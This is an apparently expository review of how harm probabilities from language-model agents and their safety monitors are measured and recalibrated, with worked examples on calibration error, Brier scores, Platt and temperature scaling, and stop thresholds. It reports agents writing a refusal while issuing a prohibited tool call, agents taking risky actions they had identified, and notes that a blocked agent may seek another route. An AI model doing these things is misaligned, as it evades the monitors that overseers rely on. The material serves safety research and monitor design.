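# Training and recalibrating the harm probabilities of language-model agents

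## What a harm probability means and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in steps by calling tools, such as a shell, a web browser or a payment service. Some of its actions can do damage, such as deleting files that somebody still needs or sending a payment to the wrong account. Before an action runs, the agent or a second model that monitors it can output a probability that the action will cause harm. A person or a program can then use that probability to decide whether to let the action run, send it for review or block it. This only works if the probability has a known relation to how often harm follows. The usual name for that relation is calibration, which means that of all the actions rated at 10%, one in ten should turn out harmful.

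Raw scores from language models often fail this test. Much of the research on correcting them is about related quantities, such as an agent's confidence that it will finish its task. Those results apply only partly to harm probabilities, so the definitions matter more here than usual.

### The event, the period and the history

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task: the instructions, the actions and the tool results, in order. Write *h* for the trajectory so far and *a* for the action that the agent proposes next. The harm probability is

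P(harm within a stated period | *h*, *a*),

the chance that a defined harmful event happens within that period if the agent carries out *a* after *h*. Nobody can check such a number until someone has filled in each part of the expression.

To have a probability, harm has to be defined as an event that either happens or does not. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) treats harm as a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on the current situation and the proposed action, and proposes declining any action for which that probability is too high. The paper leaves open what counts as harm. In practice an operator has to define it, and a hospital's definition will differ from a game studio's.

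A harm probability depends just as much on the period it covers. Wang and Wei (2025), in *ProbGuard*, give the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot turns the stove on, the chance of a violation is zero within the next minute but may be large within the next hour. Their monitor sorts situations into a small set of states and counts how often the agent moved from one to another in past runs (31 of 184 recorded moves out of "stove off, robot in the kitchen" led to "stove on"). From these counts it computes the chance of staying safe from the current state onwards. The result therefore depends on what the agent tends to do next, so a new version of the agent can change the harm probability of the same action.

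The history matters because, as *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for testing agents' awareness of risk, notes, the same request can be reasonable in one situation and unsafe in another. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it a minute ago and serious if it holds the only copy of the accounts. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate mobile phones, computes its risk score from the proposed action together with the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history.

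### Three numbers that are easy to mistake for it

The most common substitute for a harm probability is confidence in task success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an agent writes a number from 0 to 100 beside every action, and the target is the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given the history so far. One minus that probability is the probability of failure, which is different from the probability of harm. An agent can delete the only backup while successfully finishing a report, or fail to find the right web page without hurting anyone. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about single actions in *CASEL*. A read-only search and an irreversible money transfer may both have a 20% chance of being wrong, but the agent can easily repeat the search.

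A second line of work estimates the probability that a text is unsafe. It uses guard models, which are separate models that classify requests, outputs or actions as safe or unsafe. In *ProbGuard* (a different system from Wang and Wei's monitor of the same name), Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a partly written answer will end up unsafe. They sample 16 continuations from the same point, have a judge model rate each one, and average the ratings. The result closely resembles a harm probability in form, with an event, a history and a horizon, but the event is a piece of text. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes unsafe advice, attempted tool calls that were blocked, and real changes to the state of the world. It also reports cases where agents wrote a refusal alongside a prohibited tool call, which a monitor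 that reads only the language would have passed.

Language models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so the probability that a model refuses a request should not be read as an estimate of the request's risk. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* identifies one direction in a model's internal activations that tracks harmfulness and another that tracks refusal. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction can make the model treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas pushing them along the refusal direction tends to make it refuse without reversing its judgment of harmfulness. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to a reasoning model, GPT-OSS, where the two directions are close to perpendicular (a cosine of 0.16).

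A model can have a usable estimate of harm that hardly affects its willingness to act. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) compares agents' ability to identify the risk in a trajectory with what they do in the same situation. Even agents that could identify the risk tended to take the risky action, and on average they passed only 13.3% of the execution tests. A separate verifier built from the same base models, which criticised proposed actions and rejected risky ones, cut risky executions by 55.3%.

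### Getting a number out of a model

Suppose a monitor receives this prompt:

> An agent is clearing disk space on a company server. It proposes to run `rm -r /srv/archive/2023`. If it does, will anyone need one of the deleted files back within seven days? Answer yes or no.

The model's output layer gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. If "yes" has a logit of 1.1 and "no" a logit of 3.0, the probability of "yes" between the two is 1/(1 + e^1.9), or about 0.13. This is a token probability, which is computed from the model's output distribution rather than stated in its answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) explains that instruction-tuned guard models produce their probabilities this way, using label words that vary by model ("safe" and "unsafe", "yes" and "no"). The difference between the two logits, here −1.9, is the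 log-odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1−*p*), and most corrections work on that scale.

Alternatively, the prompt can end with "State the probability as a percentage", and the model writes a verbalized estimate such as "15%". This method needs no access to the output distribution, but a program has to find the number in the text and handle responses without one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* counts a missing or malformed tag as 0.5. That default is neutral enough for predicting task success, but for harms that happen in 2% of cases it would be a false alarm nearly every time.

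### Calibration, ranking and one worked example

For example, an agent might make 1,000 tool calls, of which 20 cause harm. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the event happens, is 2%. A scorer assigns a harm probability of 0.60 to 100 of the calls, and 18 of those cause harm. It assigns 0.10 to the other 900, and 2 of those cause harm.

Perfect calibration would mean that among the calls with score *p*, a share *p* is harmful, for every *p* in use. Here the observed shares are 18% and 0.22%, so both scores are far too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises this by grouping cases with similar scores, taking the gap between average score and observed frequency in each group, and averaging the gaps by group size:

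ECE = 0.1 × |0.60 − 0.18| + 0.9 × |0.10 − 0.0022| = 0.130.

Discrimination is the separate ability to rank harmful cases above harmless ones. The common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful call has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The scorer's probabilities are wrong, but it still ranks well, with an AUROC of 0.91, because 18 of the 20 harmful calls are in the small high-scoring group.

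Real guard models show the same combination. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which measures the detection of unsafe text, finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the strongest classifiers in its comparison, have less reliable confidence estimates than its own model, LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard's average ECE is 0.0875. The paper also counts wrong verdicts given with more than 90% confidence, which an average over all scores can hide.

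The Brier score takes both virtues into account. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for harm and 0 for no harm, and lower is better. It is also a proper scoring rule, which means that stating one's true probability gives the best expected score. The proof takes one line. If harm has true probability *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected loss is

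*p*(1−*q*)² + (1−*p*)*q*² = (*q*−*p*)² + *p*(1−*p*).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the squared term is zero only when *q* = *p*, so that forecast gives the smallest expected loss. If the rule used the absolute difference instead of the squared one, the expected loss would be *p* + *q*(1−2*p*), which is smallest at *q* = 0 for any event less likely than not. A forecaster trained on that rule would learn to give every rare harm a probability of zero.

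The scorer's Brier score is 0.043. Assigning 2% to every call gives a much better score of 0.0196. Replacing the scorer's probabilities of 0.60 and 0.10 with the observed frequencies of harm at those scores, 0.18 and 0.0022, lowers its Brier score to 0.0168 without changing the order of the calls.

| Forecast | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores (0.60 and 0.10) | 0.130 | 0.91 | 0.0430 |
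| Constant 2% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.0196 |
| Corrected scores (0.18 and 0.0022) | 0 | 0.91 | 0.0168 |

A standard decomposition of the Brier score shows where the differences come from. The score equals the base-rate term, 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating harmful cases from harmless ones. For the raw scores, the penalty is 0.0262 and the credit is 0.0028. The correction removes the whole penalty and leaves the credit unchanged. A correction that only maps each score to a new one cannot increase the credit, because it uses no information beyond the score.

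The constant forecast has an ECE of zero but is useless for choosing between actions. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue against ECE partly with this example. They say calibration metrics ignore discrimination, so these metrics should be used to diagnose a system during development and never to judge how good it is. To judge a system, they recommend expected proper scores, preferably normalised. Here, normalising by dividing by the constant forecast's score gives 2.19 for the raw scores and 0.85 for the corrected ones. A value above 1 means the forecast is worse than one that uses only the base rate.

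The degenerate case occurs in practice. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B to forecast its own success in ALFWorld, a simulated household. Its forecasts ranked worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.293. After recalibration, the calibration error measured over all steps together fell below 0.001, but the AUROC was 0.498. Recalibration had made the forecasts nearly constant, yet this estimator would have come first in a table that reported only calibration error. A milder version appears in the simulation behind *CASEL*, where recalibrating the estimated probability of a faulty action cut the ECE by 94.5% but the Brier score by only 9.3%.

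Another weakness of ECE for rare harms is that its value depends on how the evaluator groups the predictions. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of groups can change which method scores best. With ten groups of equal width, a call rated 0.1% and a call rated 9% land in the same group, where overestimates and underestimates cancel. Small samples are a problem for every metric. Two harmful calls out of 900 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 0.8%, so the "0.0022" in the example is much less certain than it looks. Calls that the monitor blocks produce no outcome, so Lin and colleagues advise switching off the blocking during evaluation or correcting for the selection. Switching it off is easier when the possible harm is a failed household chore than when it is a lost database.

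### One step and a whole trajectory

An agent usually takes many steps, so a small chance of harm at each step can add up to a large chance overall. If each of twenty steps has a 2% chance of harm and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one harm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that the steps are independent. The chance of any harm is 2% if one hidden mistake makes either all twenty steps harmful or none, and 40% if no two steps are ever harmful together. The step estimates can be perfectly calibrated anywhere in that range. Lin and colleagues prove that calibrated step probabilities don't determine the probability for the whole task. In their example, two steps both succeed if a coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 0.25,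 but the true chance that both succeed is 0.5. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 0.25 but the true chance is zero.

Let λ be the chance that a given step causes harm, given that no earlier step has. Because λ is conditional, the chance of completing the trajectory without harm is exactly the product of (1−λ) over all steps, even if the steps depend on one another. λ is harder to estimate for later steps because fewer trajectories reach them without harm.

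Lin and colleagues measured the size of the error in ALFWorld, a household game, again for task progress, not harm. An agent built on Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps, and a step counted as correct if it did not lengthen the expert planner's remaining route to the goal. Multiplying the average success rates of the first twenty steps predicted that 49% of episodes would have no wrong step by then, but the actual figure was 62%. Multiplication overstated the risk because mistakes clustered in the same episodes. Harms may well cluster too, since one misread instruction can lead to a whole series of harmful commands, but the size of the effect in ALFWorld should not be assumed to hold for harms.

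Expected damage is easier to combine across steps than the chance of any damage. *CASEL* points out that expected losses add up without any assumption of independence, so twenty steps at 2% give 0.4 expected harms in all three cases above. An operator who pays for each incident can use this sum. An operator for whom a single incident is a disaster needs the chance of at least one, which depends on how harms at different steps are related. In both calculations, the periods the probabilities cover must not overlap. If every step's probability covers the next hour, the same kitchen fire is included in several of them, and both the sum and the product count it repeatedly.

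Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, object to using ordinary ECE for long tasks because one failed step can ruin an attempt regardless of the confidence at the other steps. They score a trajectory by its last, lowest or average step confidence and compare that score with task success. None of these scores would be adequate for harm, because in the twenty-step example all three equal 98%, while the chance of finishing without harm is 67%. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026), which deals with limits on risk over whole trajectories, combines the risks of individual steps in a way closer to the 33% calculation, so a large total can come from one severe step or several moderate ones.

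The accuracy of an agent's forecasts can also change over a trajectory. The Qwen agent's forecasts of its own success averaged 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Such errors partly cancel when all steps are pooled. Harm forecasts could be checked for this by comparing stated and observed rates separately for early and late actions, and reporting the number of cases in each group.

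### When stopping is worth its cost

Suppose a harmful call causes a loss of *H*, and stopping a call causes a loss of *C* whether or not it would have done harm. Letting a call with harm probability *p* run has an expected loss of *pH*, while stopping it has a certain loss of *C*. So the operator should stop the call when *pH* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*.

Small differences in Brier score can matter a great deal when harm is rare and expensive. Suppose each harm among the 1,000 calls costs $1,000 and each stop costs $50 of somebody's time, so that stopping a call is worthwhile when its probability of harm exceeds 5%. The raw scores of 0.60 and 0.10 both exceed this threshold, so the operator stops every call, at a cost of $50,000. The constant forecast of 2% never exceeds it, so every call runs and the 20 harms cost $20,000. With the corrected scores, the operator stops the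 100 calls at 0.18 and lets the 900 at 0.0022 run, which costs $5,000 for the stops and $2,000 for the two remaining harms. Compared with the constant forecast, the corrected scores improve the Brier score by about 15% and reduce the total cost by 65%.

Ferrer and Ramos construct proper scoring rules from decisions. They choose the action that minimises expected loss according to the forecast, then score the forecast by the loss that results. The rule is proper because reporting something other than the true probability can't lower the expected loss.

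Multiplying by *H* can substantially reduce harm. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared several versions of their *CASEL* safeguard that had the same interventions and computing budget. Harmful side effects occurred in 14.75% of trajectories when actions were ranked by the probability of a fault alone, and in 5.82% when they were ranked by probability times consequence, though the second rule sent more actions to a human for approval. Using uncalibrated scores in the main version of the safeguard raised the rate by only 1.20 percentage points. The fixed budget probably explains part of that small effect, because it roughly determines how much checking takes place, so the scores mainly affect where it happens. The simulation assumes how well each intervention works, so it is better evidence for how the rules rank than for the size of the gains.

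The simple rule assumes that stopping removes the harm completely. A check that misses a share *g* of harmful calls saves only (1−*g*)*pH*, so the threshold rises. The simulation assumes that verification leaves 42% of faults in place. In the dollar example, a $50 check of that quality would be worth running only if the probability of harm exceeded 8.6%.

Interventions can also do damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted agents' task failures with an AUROC of 0.94, and used it to decide when to undo a step or insert a warning. On a question-answering benchmark, the success rate of one agent model, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to at most 38.5%. If interventions rescue a share *r* of the attempts that would have failed and ruin a share *d* of those that would have succeeded, they help only when the failure rate without intervention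 exceeds *d*/(*r*+*d*). In a pilot on ALFWorld, *r* was about 12% and *d* about 56%, which put the break-even point at 82%. These results concern task failures, and blocking a payment is blunter than interrupting an agent's reasoning, but an agent whose command is blocked may also look for another way to carry it out.

Lin and colleagues state the general condition in terms of the expected benefit of intervening compared with continuing. Two situations can have the same risk but very different benefits. For example, an email to the wrong person is harder to reverse than opening the wrong file. A threshold on the harm probability is the best rule only if the benefit of intervening rises with the risk. This seems a fair approximation for a single irreversible action that someone can cleanly block, but it may not be for a long job that is already half done.

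Researchers have tried four ways of obtaining numbers suitable for such a rule, or of managing without them. Post-hoc recalibration fits a function that turns the model's raw scores into better probabilities without changing the model. The simplest version is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds by one fitted number. Calibration rewards train the model itself to give accurate estimates. A third approach trains a separate predictor on trajectories with known outcomes. A fourth chooses a threshold that keeps the rate of harm below a limit, so the score only has to rank cases by risk. Researchers disagree about whether to start from token probabilities or stated percentages, whether training a model to be cautious distorts its estimates, and whether a correction fitted on one set of tools and environments works on others.

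## The case for rescaling the scores a model already gives

The raw scores in the 1,000-call example rank the calls well and are wrong only in their scale. People who favour post-hoc recalibration think many real scores are like this. If they are right, a formula with one or two fitted numbers can correct the scale. To fit it, the operator needs past cases with known outcomes but doesn't need access to the model's weights. Refitting it takes less than a second.

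Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) made rescaling popular in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They found that the large image classifiers of the time were overconfident. They suggested that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more confident. Its probabilities then drift towards 0 and 1, though they still rank examples well.

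### Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Let *z* be the log-odds of the raw score, and let σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the function that turns log-odds back into a probability. Temperature scaling computes

*q* = σ(*z*/*T*), with *T* > 0.

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and a temperature below 1 pushes scores towards 0 or 1. Platt scaling has a slope and an intercept:

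*q* = σ(*az* + *b*).

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with *b* = 0 (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). Both methods are usually fitted by minimising the log loss on a calibration set of labelled cases. The log loss of a case is −ln of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule.

Isotonic regression finds the never-decreasing function *f* that minimises the sum of (*f*(*p*) − *y*)² over the calibration cases, where *p* is the raw score and *y* is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. There is no other condition on *f*, so it doesn't have to follow a particular formula. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher harm rate. The result is a step function with one probability per step.

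Guo and colleagues compared these methods on image and text classifiers. For a 110-layer network that sorted images into 100 classes, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, and isotonic regression cut it to 5.0%. A much more flexible method with a full matrix of weights raised the ECE to 25.5%, because it overfitted the calibration set. On the only two-class task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, isotonic regression did slightly better than temperature scaling (1.65% against 1.84%).

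These experiments measured a classifier's confidence in the label it had chosen, mostly with many classes. One number is enough to correct a classifier that is only overconfident, but a harm score can also have errors that one number cannot fix.

### Why a temperature is not enough for rare harm

In the 1,000-call example, the raw scores of 0.60 and 0.10 have log-odds of 0.41 and −2.20. The observed frequencies, 0.18 and 0.0022, have log-odds of −1.52 and −6.11. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of each raw score by a positive number, so 0.41 stays positive and the rescaled score for 0.60 is above 0.5 at every temperature.

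Fitting the temperature moves that score in the wrong direction. The temperature with the lowest log loss is about 0.50, because the 900 low-scoring calls, nearly all harmless, outweigh the other 100. This temperature lowers 0.10 to 0.013 and raises 0.60 to 0.69.

Platt scaling with a slope of 1.76 and an intercept of −2.23 gives the observed frequencies. For the high score, 1.76 × 0.405 − 2.23 gives log-odds of −1.52, or a probability of 0.18. The fit is exact only because the example has two distinct scores and the method has two free parameters. With real scores, the curve passes near the observed frequencies.

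| Correction | 0.60 becomes | 0.10 becomes | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.130 | 0.0430 |
| Temperature, *T* = 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.013 | 0.060 | 0.0429 |
| Platt scaling | 0.18 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.0168 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.18 | 0.0022 | 0 | 0.0168 |

Temperature scaling halves the ECE but barely changes the Brier score. The scaled scores happen to produce good decisions at the 5% threshold used earlier, since 0.69 is above it and 0.013 is below it. If each stop cost $300 instead of $50, the threshold would be 30%. An operator using the temperature-scaled scores would then stop all 100 high-scoring calls, paying $30,000 to prevent $18,000 of damage. With the Platt-scaled scores, the operator would correctly let them run.

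The slope and the intercept correct different errors. A slope above 1 means the raw scores were too close together. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces this reading to David Cox, who fitted such a slope in 1958 as a test of calibration. The intercept corrects scores that are consistently too high or too low. If a monitor is overcautious and adds about the same amount to the log-odds of every call, an intercept removes the excess, which a temperature can't do.

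Mattei and Loureiro also prove that temperature scaling is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the top label. This is useful for an image classifier because its accuracy stays the same. With two labels, however, it means that no score can cross 0.5. Harm with a 2% base rate rarely reaches a true probability of 0.5, and an operator with a 5% threshold has no reason to keep scores from crossing 0.5. So Platt scaling seems the better default for harm probabilities, even though temperature scaling is better known.

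### How many labelled cases it takes

Whether a few labelled cases are enough depends mainly on how many of them are harmful. If 2% of calls are harmful, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no harmful calls. Nothing then stops the intercept in Platt scaling from falling without limit, and every probability goes to zero.

Temperature scaling fails in a related way. Mattei and Loureiro show that if every calibration case is on the correct side of 0.5, the best temperature is zero, which turns all scores into certainties. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 or smoothing the labels slightly, as Platt did in his original method. His method gives each of *N* harmless cases a target of 1/(*N* + 2) instead of 0, so 50 harmless calls and no harmful ones lead to an estimate of about 2%.

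With *k* harmful cases, the standard error of the base rate's log-odds is roughly 1/√*k*. Twenty harmful cases are enough to estimate the odds to within a factor of about 1.5 at 95% confidence, and five to within about 2.4. Collecting 20 takes about 1,000 labelled calls if 2% of calls are harmful, and about 200,000 if one in 10,000 is.

An operator can save effort by labelling a larger share of the high-scoring calls and weighting the labelled calls to correct for the uneven sampling. In the example, labelling all 100 high-scoring calls and 100 of the others would find 18 harmful ones with a fifth of the work. But it would probably find none among the low-scoring calls, which run without review.

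Isotonic regression needs even more data. According to *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), isotonic regression can correct errors that don't follow Platt's S-shaped curve, but its estimates vary more from one sample to the next. Its estimates are also unreliable at the ends of the scale. If none of the 400 lowest-scoring calibration calls caused harm, it gives all such calls a probability of exactly zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 0.7%. The expected loss from such a call would then be zero, however large the possible loss, so checking it would never be justified.

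*Beyond ECE* (2026) found this problem in practice when it tested XGBoost classifiers, which are built from decision trees, on 15 datasets. Its test for excessive confidence flagged 6 datasets with the raw scores, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling. Setting a minimum value for the lowest step would prevent the zeros, but the operator would have to choose that value by judgment.

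### Rescaling a probability that the model wrote

A verbalized estimate has no logit, but we can convert it to log-odds, so "15%" becomes ln(0.15/0.85) = −1.73. Mattei and Loureiro show that a temperature has the same effect on log-probabilities as on the original logits, so rescaling works just as well from the probability.

A common mistake is to apply temperature scaling to stated probabilities without first converting them to logits. Temperature-scaling software usually takes logits as input and applies softmax, the function that turns a list of logits into probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) shows that applying softmax to probabilities instead distorts them. With two labels, every output before scaling falls between 0.27 and 0.73, so a stated 1% becomes 27%.

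The fitted temperature then has to compensate for this distortion. In one of their tests, the stated probabilities were overconfident, which calls for a temperature above 1, but the fit on the distorted scale gave 0.31. At that temperature, a stated 1% becomes 4.1% and a stated 0.1% becomes 3.8%, so a tenfold difference in risk almost disappears in the range where rare harms lie.

Wang and colleagues converted the probabilities properly and fitted temperatures for three models. They measured whether the models classified texts correctly, not whether harm occurred. On film reviews, scaling lowered the ECE of Claude 3 Sonnet from 5.2% to 1.0% and that of Mixtral from 3.4% to 1.8%. On a task with six emotions, it lowered Claude 3 Sonnet's ECE from 7.8% to 3.9% but worsened its log loss, a proper scoring rule, from 2.11 to 2.30.

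Stated values of 0 and 1 have infinite log-odds, so no slope or intercept can change them. The usual fix is to replace 0 with a small number, but the result depends heavily on the number chosen. With the slope and intercept from the 1,000-call example, replacing 0 with 1% gives about 1 in 30,000, and replacing it with 0.1% gives about 1 in 1.8 million, but no data supports either figure. It would be safer to treat "0%" as its own category and use the observed harm rate for calls given that score, with some smoothing.

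Models also tend to state round numbers. Wang and colleagues found that, without further instruction, the stated probabilities clustered on about 11 values, from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. This scale has no values between 0 and 10%, so an operator with a 5% threshold can't distinguish a call at 1% from one at 4%. Both probably have a stated value of 0, and no later correction can separate them.

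Asking for two decimals spread the answers out. For Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews, it cut the largest calibration gap in any group from 52.5 to 10.2 percentage points, although the average gap rose from 1.0 to 1.8. For rare harms, asking for the number of cases per thousand might work better than either format, but the extra digits help only if the model can tell such small risks apart.

### What rescaling did for guard models

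*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* tested nine guard models on twelve public benchmarks. The outcome was whether a human or a benchmark had labelled a text unsafe, and the expected calibration error (ECE) measured the gap between a model's confidence in the label it chose and its accuracy. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% on users' requests (WildGuard) and 11.4% on models' answers (MD-Judge). Most of the models were overconfident, with many scores above 90%.

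A model can classify texts accurately and still give poorly calibrated probabilities. On requests designed to slip past safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe texts caught.

The researchers fitted a temperature for each model on XSTest, a set of 450 requests, and applied it to all the other benchmarks. The gains were small. Llama Guard's average expected calibration error (ECE) on requests fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but MD-Judge's average ECE on answers rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

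A temperature fitted on 100 cases from the target dataset, WildGuardMix, did better than one fitted on the 450 borrowed cases. For Llama Guard, it cut the ECE on requests from 28.6% to 19.9%, while the borrowed temperature cut it only to 26.0%. This suggests that even a small number of relevant labels is useful. But an error of about 20 points is still very large, which shows the limits of using a temperature.

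The study tested contextual calibration, which works like an intercept and needs no labeled data, but it did not fit Platt scaling. Contextual calibration feeds the guard model a blank input and divides each label's probability by the probability the model gave that label on the blank input. On the log-odds scale, this subtracts the same number from every score. The method gave the lowest average ECE for four of the six models tested on requests.

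The correction depends heavily on the score the model gives a blank request. WildGuard gives a blank request a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199, and a request rated 1% unsafe becomes 67% unsafe. This lowered the ECE from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests, where every request is unsafe, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where 31% of requests are.

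Aegis-Guard-Defensive leans towards caution, rating even a blank request as 71% likely to be unsafe. Removing that tilt cut its ECE on the moderation dataset from 30.2% to 15.6%, but raised it on SimpleSafetyTests from 9.7% to 17.7%. An intercept can correct a tilt towards one label, which a temperature cannot. But a blank input is a poor way to set the intercept, because the right value depends on how common unsafe cases are where the operator uses the model.

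Safety models can also be too lenient. In the study, the three Llama Guard versions missed unsafe texts more often than they flagged safe ones on most benchmarks. On WildGuardMix requests, the first version flagged 2.4% of the safe ones and missed 60.9% of the unsafe ones. Harm scores from models that err this way need to be adjusted upwards.

### A recalibrated score for tool plans

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) applies Platt scaling to a monitor that assesses an agent's plan of tool calls before any of them runs, whereas guard models judge text. The monitor computes nine features of the plan, including the number of steps, the total cost, and whether any step is irreversible, touches sensitive data or deletes something. A logistic regression turns these features into a risk score.

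The researchers held back 60 labelled plans to fit the correction. On 128 test plans, Platt scaling cut the ECE from 0.085 to 0.013 and the Brier score from 0.051 to 0.041. Isotonic regression did slightly better on both (0.012 and 0.038), although the researchers write that Platt scaling had the lowest ECE. A difference of 0.001 is not meaningful with 128 cases. They also chose Platt scaling because isotonic regression may overfit 60 cases, which is a sound reason.

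This is about the best result rescaling could produce, but the conditions were easy. The plans came from nine templates, and the labels record whether a plan counts as unsafe, not whether it did damage. Of the 128 test plans, 103 were unsafe. Sixty calibration cases drawn from such a mixture would include dozens of unsafe plans, but at a 2% base rate they would include about one. A score calibrated where 80% of plans are unsafe would also be far too high in ordinary use, unless the operator corrected it for the new base rate.

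Fixed rules do most of the detecting in NEXUS, and the score has a smaller role. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, the score determines whether the system blocks the plan or asks the user to confirm it. If the plan breaks no rules, a high score can trigger a request for confirmation. Adding the score to the rules raised the share of test plans that received the right response from 37% to 64%. The F1 for detecting unsafe plans was 0.949 with or without the score, and 0.549 with the score alone.

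On outside data, the whole system reached an F1 of 0.861 on R-Judge, a set of recorded agent trajectories, against 0.849 for the rules alone. On AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with similar benign ones, both scored 0.591. These figures measure the verdicts and don't show whether the probabilities stayed calibrated. The system did poorly on AgentHarm because many of the harmful and benign tasks use the same tools, so the monitor extracts the same features from their plans. Rescaling can't separate these cases, because plans with the same features get the same score and rescaling changes equal scores in the same way.

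### The objection from ranking

The main objection to rescaling, which generalizes that last point, is that it adds nothing if the operator is free to choose the threshold. Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, are strictly increasing functions, so they never change the order of the cases. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibration Is Not Control* that, as a result, for every threshold on the corrected score there is a threshold on the raw score that stops exactly the same cases.

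They measured this in ALFWorld, the simulated household, with task failure as the outcome. At each chosen point in an episode, they replayed the agent and tried every available option: letting it continue, handing over to an expert, or quitting. They then computed regret, the average value lost by not taking the option that turned out best. Platt scaling cut the calibration error of the agent's confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but the regret stayed at 0.318. Isotonic regression raised the regret of a second score, a learned prediction of failure, from 0.358 to 0.462, because it gave the same value to cases that had different scores.

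The experiment also shows that the failure score could not separate cases where handing over was best from cases where quitting was best. Among cases with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two were mixed along the whole range. When Zhang and colleagues used the same features and kind of model but trained the predictor on the value of the expert's intervention instead of on failure, regret fell from 0.513 to 0.094. A controller trained on intervention outcomes brought much smaller gains on two reasoning benchmarks, where the only available intervention was a second check by the same model.

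The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the operator can search for the best threshold. Zhang and colleagues say it doesn't cover a fixed numerical threshold, or rules that use probabilities and costs directly. In the 1,000-call example, an operator who searched would find that any threshold between 0.10 and 0.60 on the raw scores lowers the cost to $7,000, the same as with the corrected scores. But the search needs labelled outcomes, as recalibration does, and its result holds for only one ratio of costs.

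Calibration is more useful when costs vary between actions. The 5% threshold applies to harms that cost $1,000. If a stop still costs $50, the threshold for a payment that could lose $100,000 is 0.05%, so calls with harm probabilities of 18% and 0.22% should both stop. For a mistake that costs $200 to fix, the threshold is 25%, so both calls should run. One fitted correction works for all three costs, while an operator with raw scores would have to find a separate threshold for each.

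Rescaling can't fix a score that ranks cases badly. Recalibrating such a score gives nearly the same probability to every case, as happened with the Llama agent that Lin and colleagues tested. This at least stops the operator from acting on meaningless differences between scores. A correction has to use information besides the score to tell the cases apart.

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a small network that uses the language model's internal activations to choose a separate temperature for each token, the unit of text that the model predicts. Training rewards confidence in the model's top choice when that choice is right and pushes the probabilities towards an even spread when it is wrong. On a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a single temperature cut the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat, measured against whether its answers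 were correct, from 0.298 to 0.270, and adaptive temperatures cut it to 0.125.

This method can give different temperatures to two answers with the same raw confidence, so it can change how cases rank against one another. However, it needs access to the model's internals and still can't move the probability of a yes-or-no answer across 0.5. The way it treats errors is also poorly suited to rare harm, because an even spread between "yes" and "no" means a 50% chance of harm.

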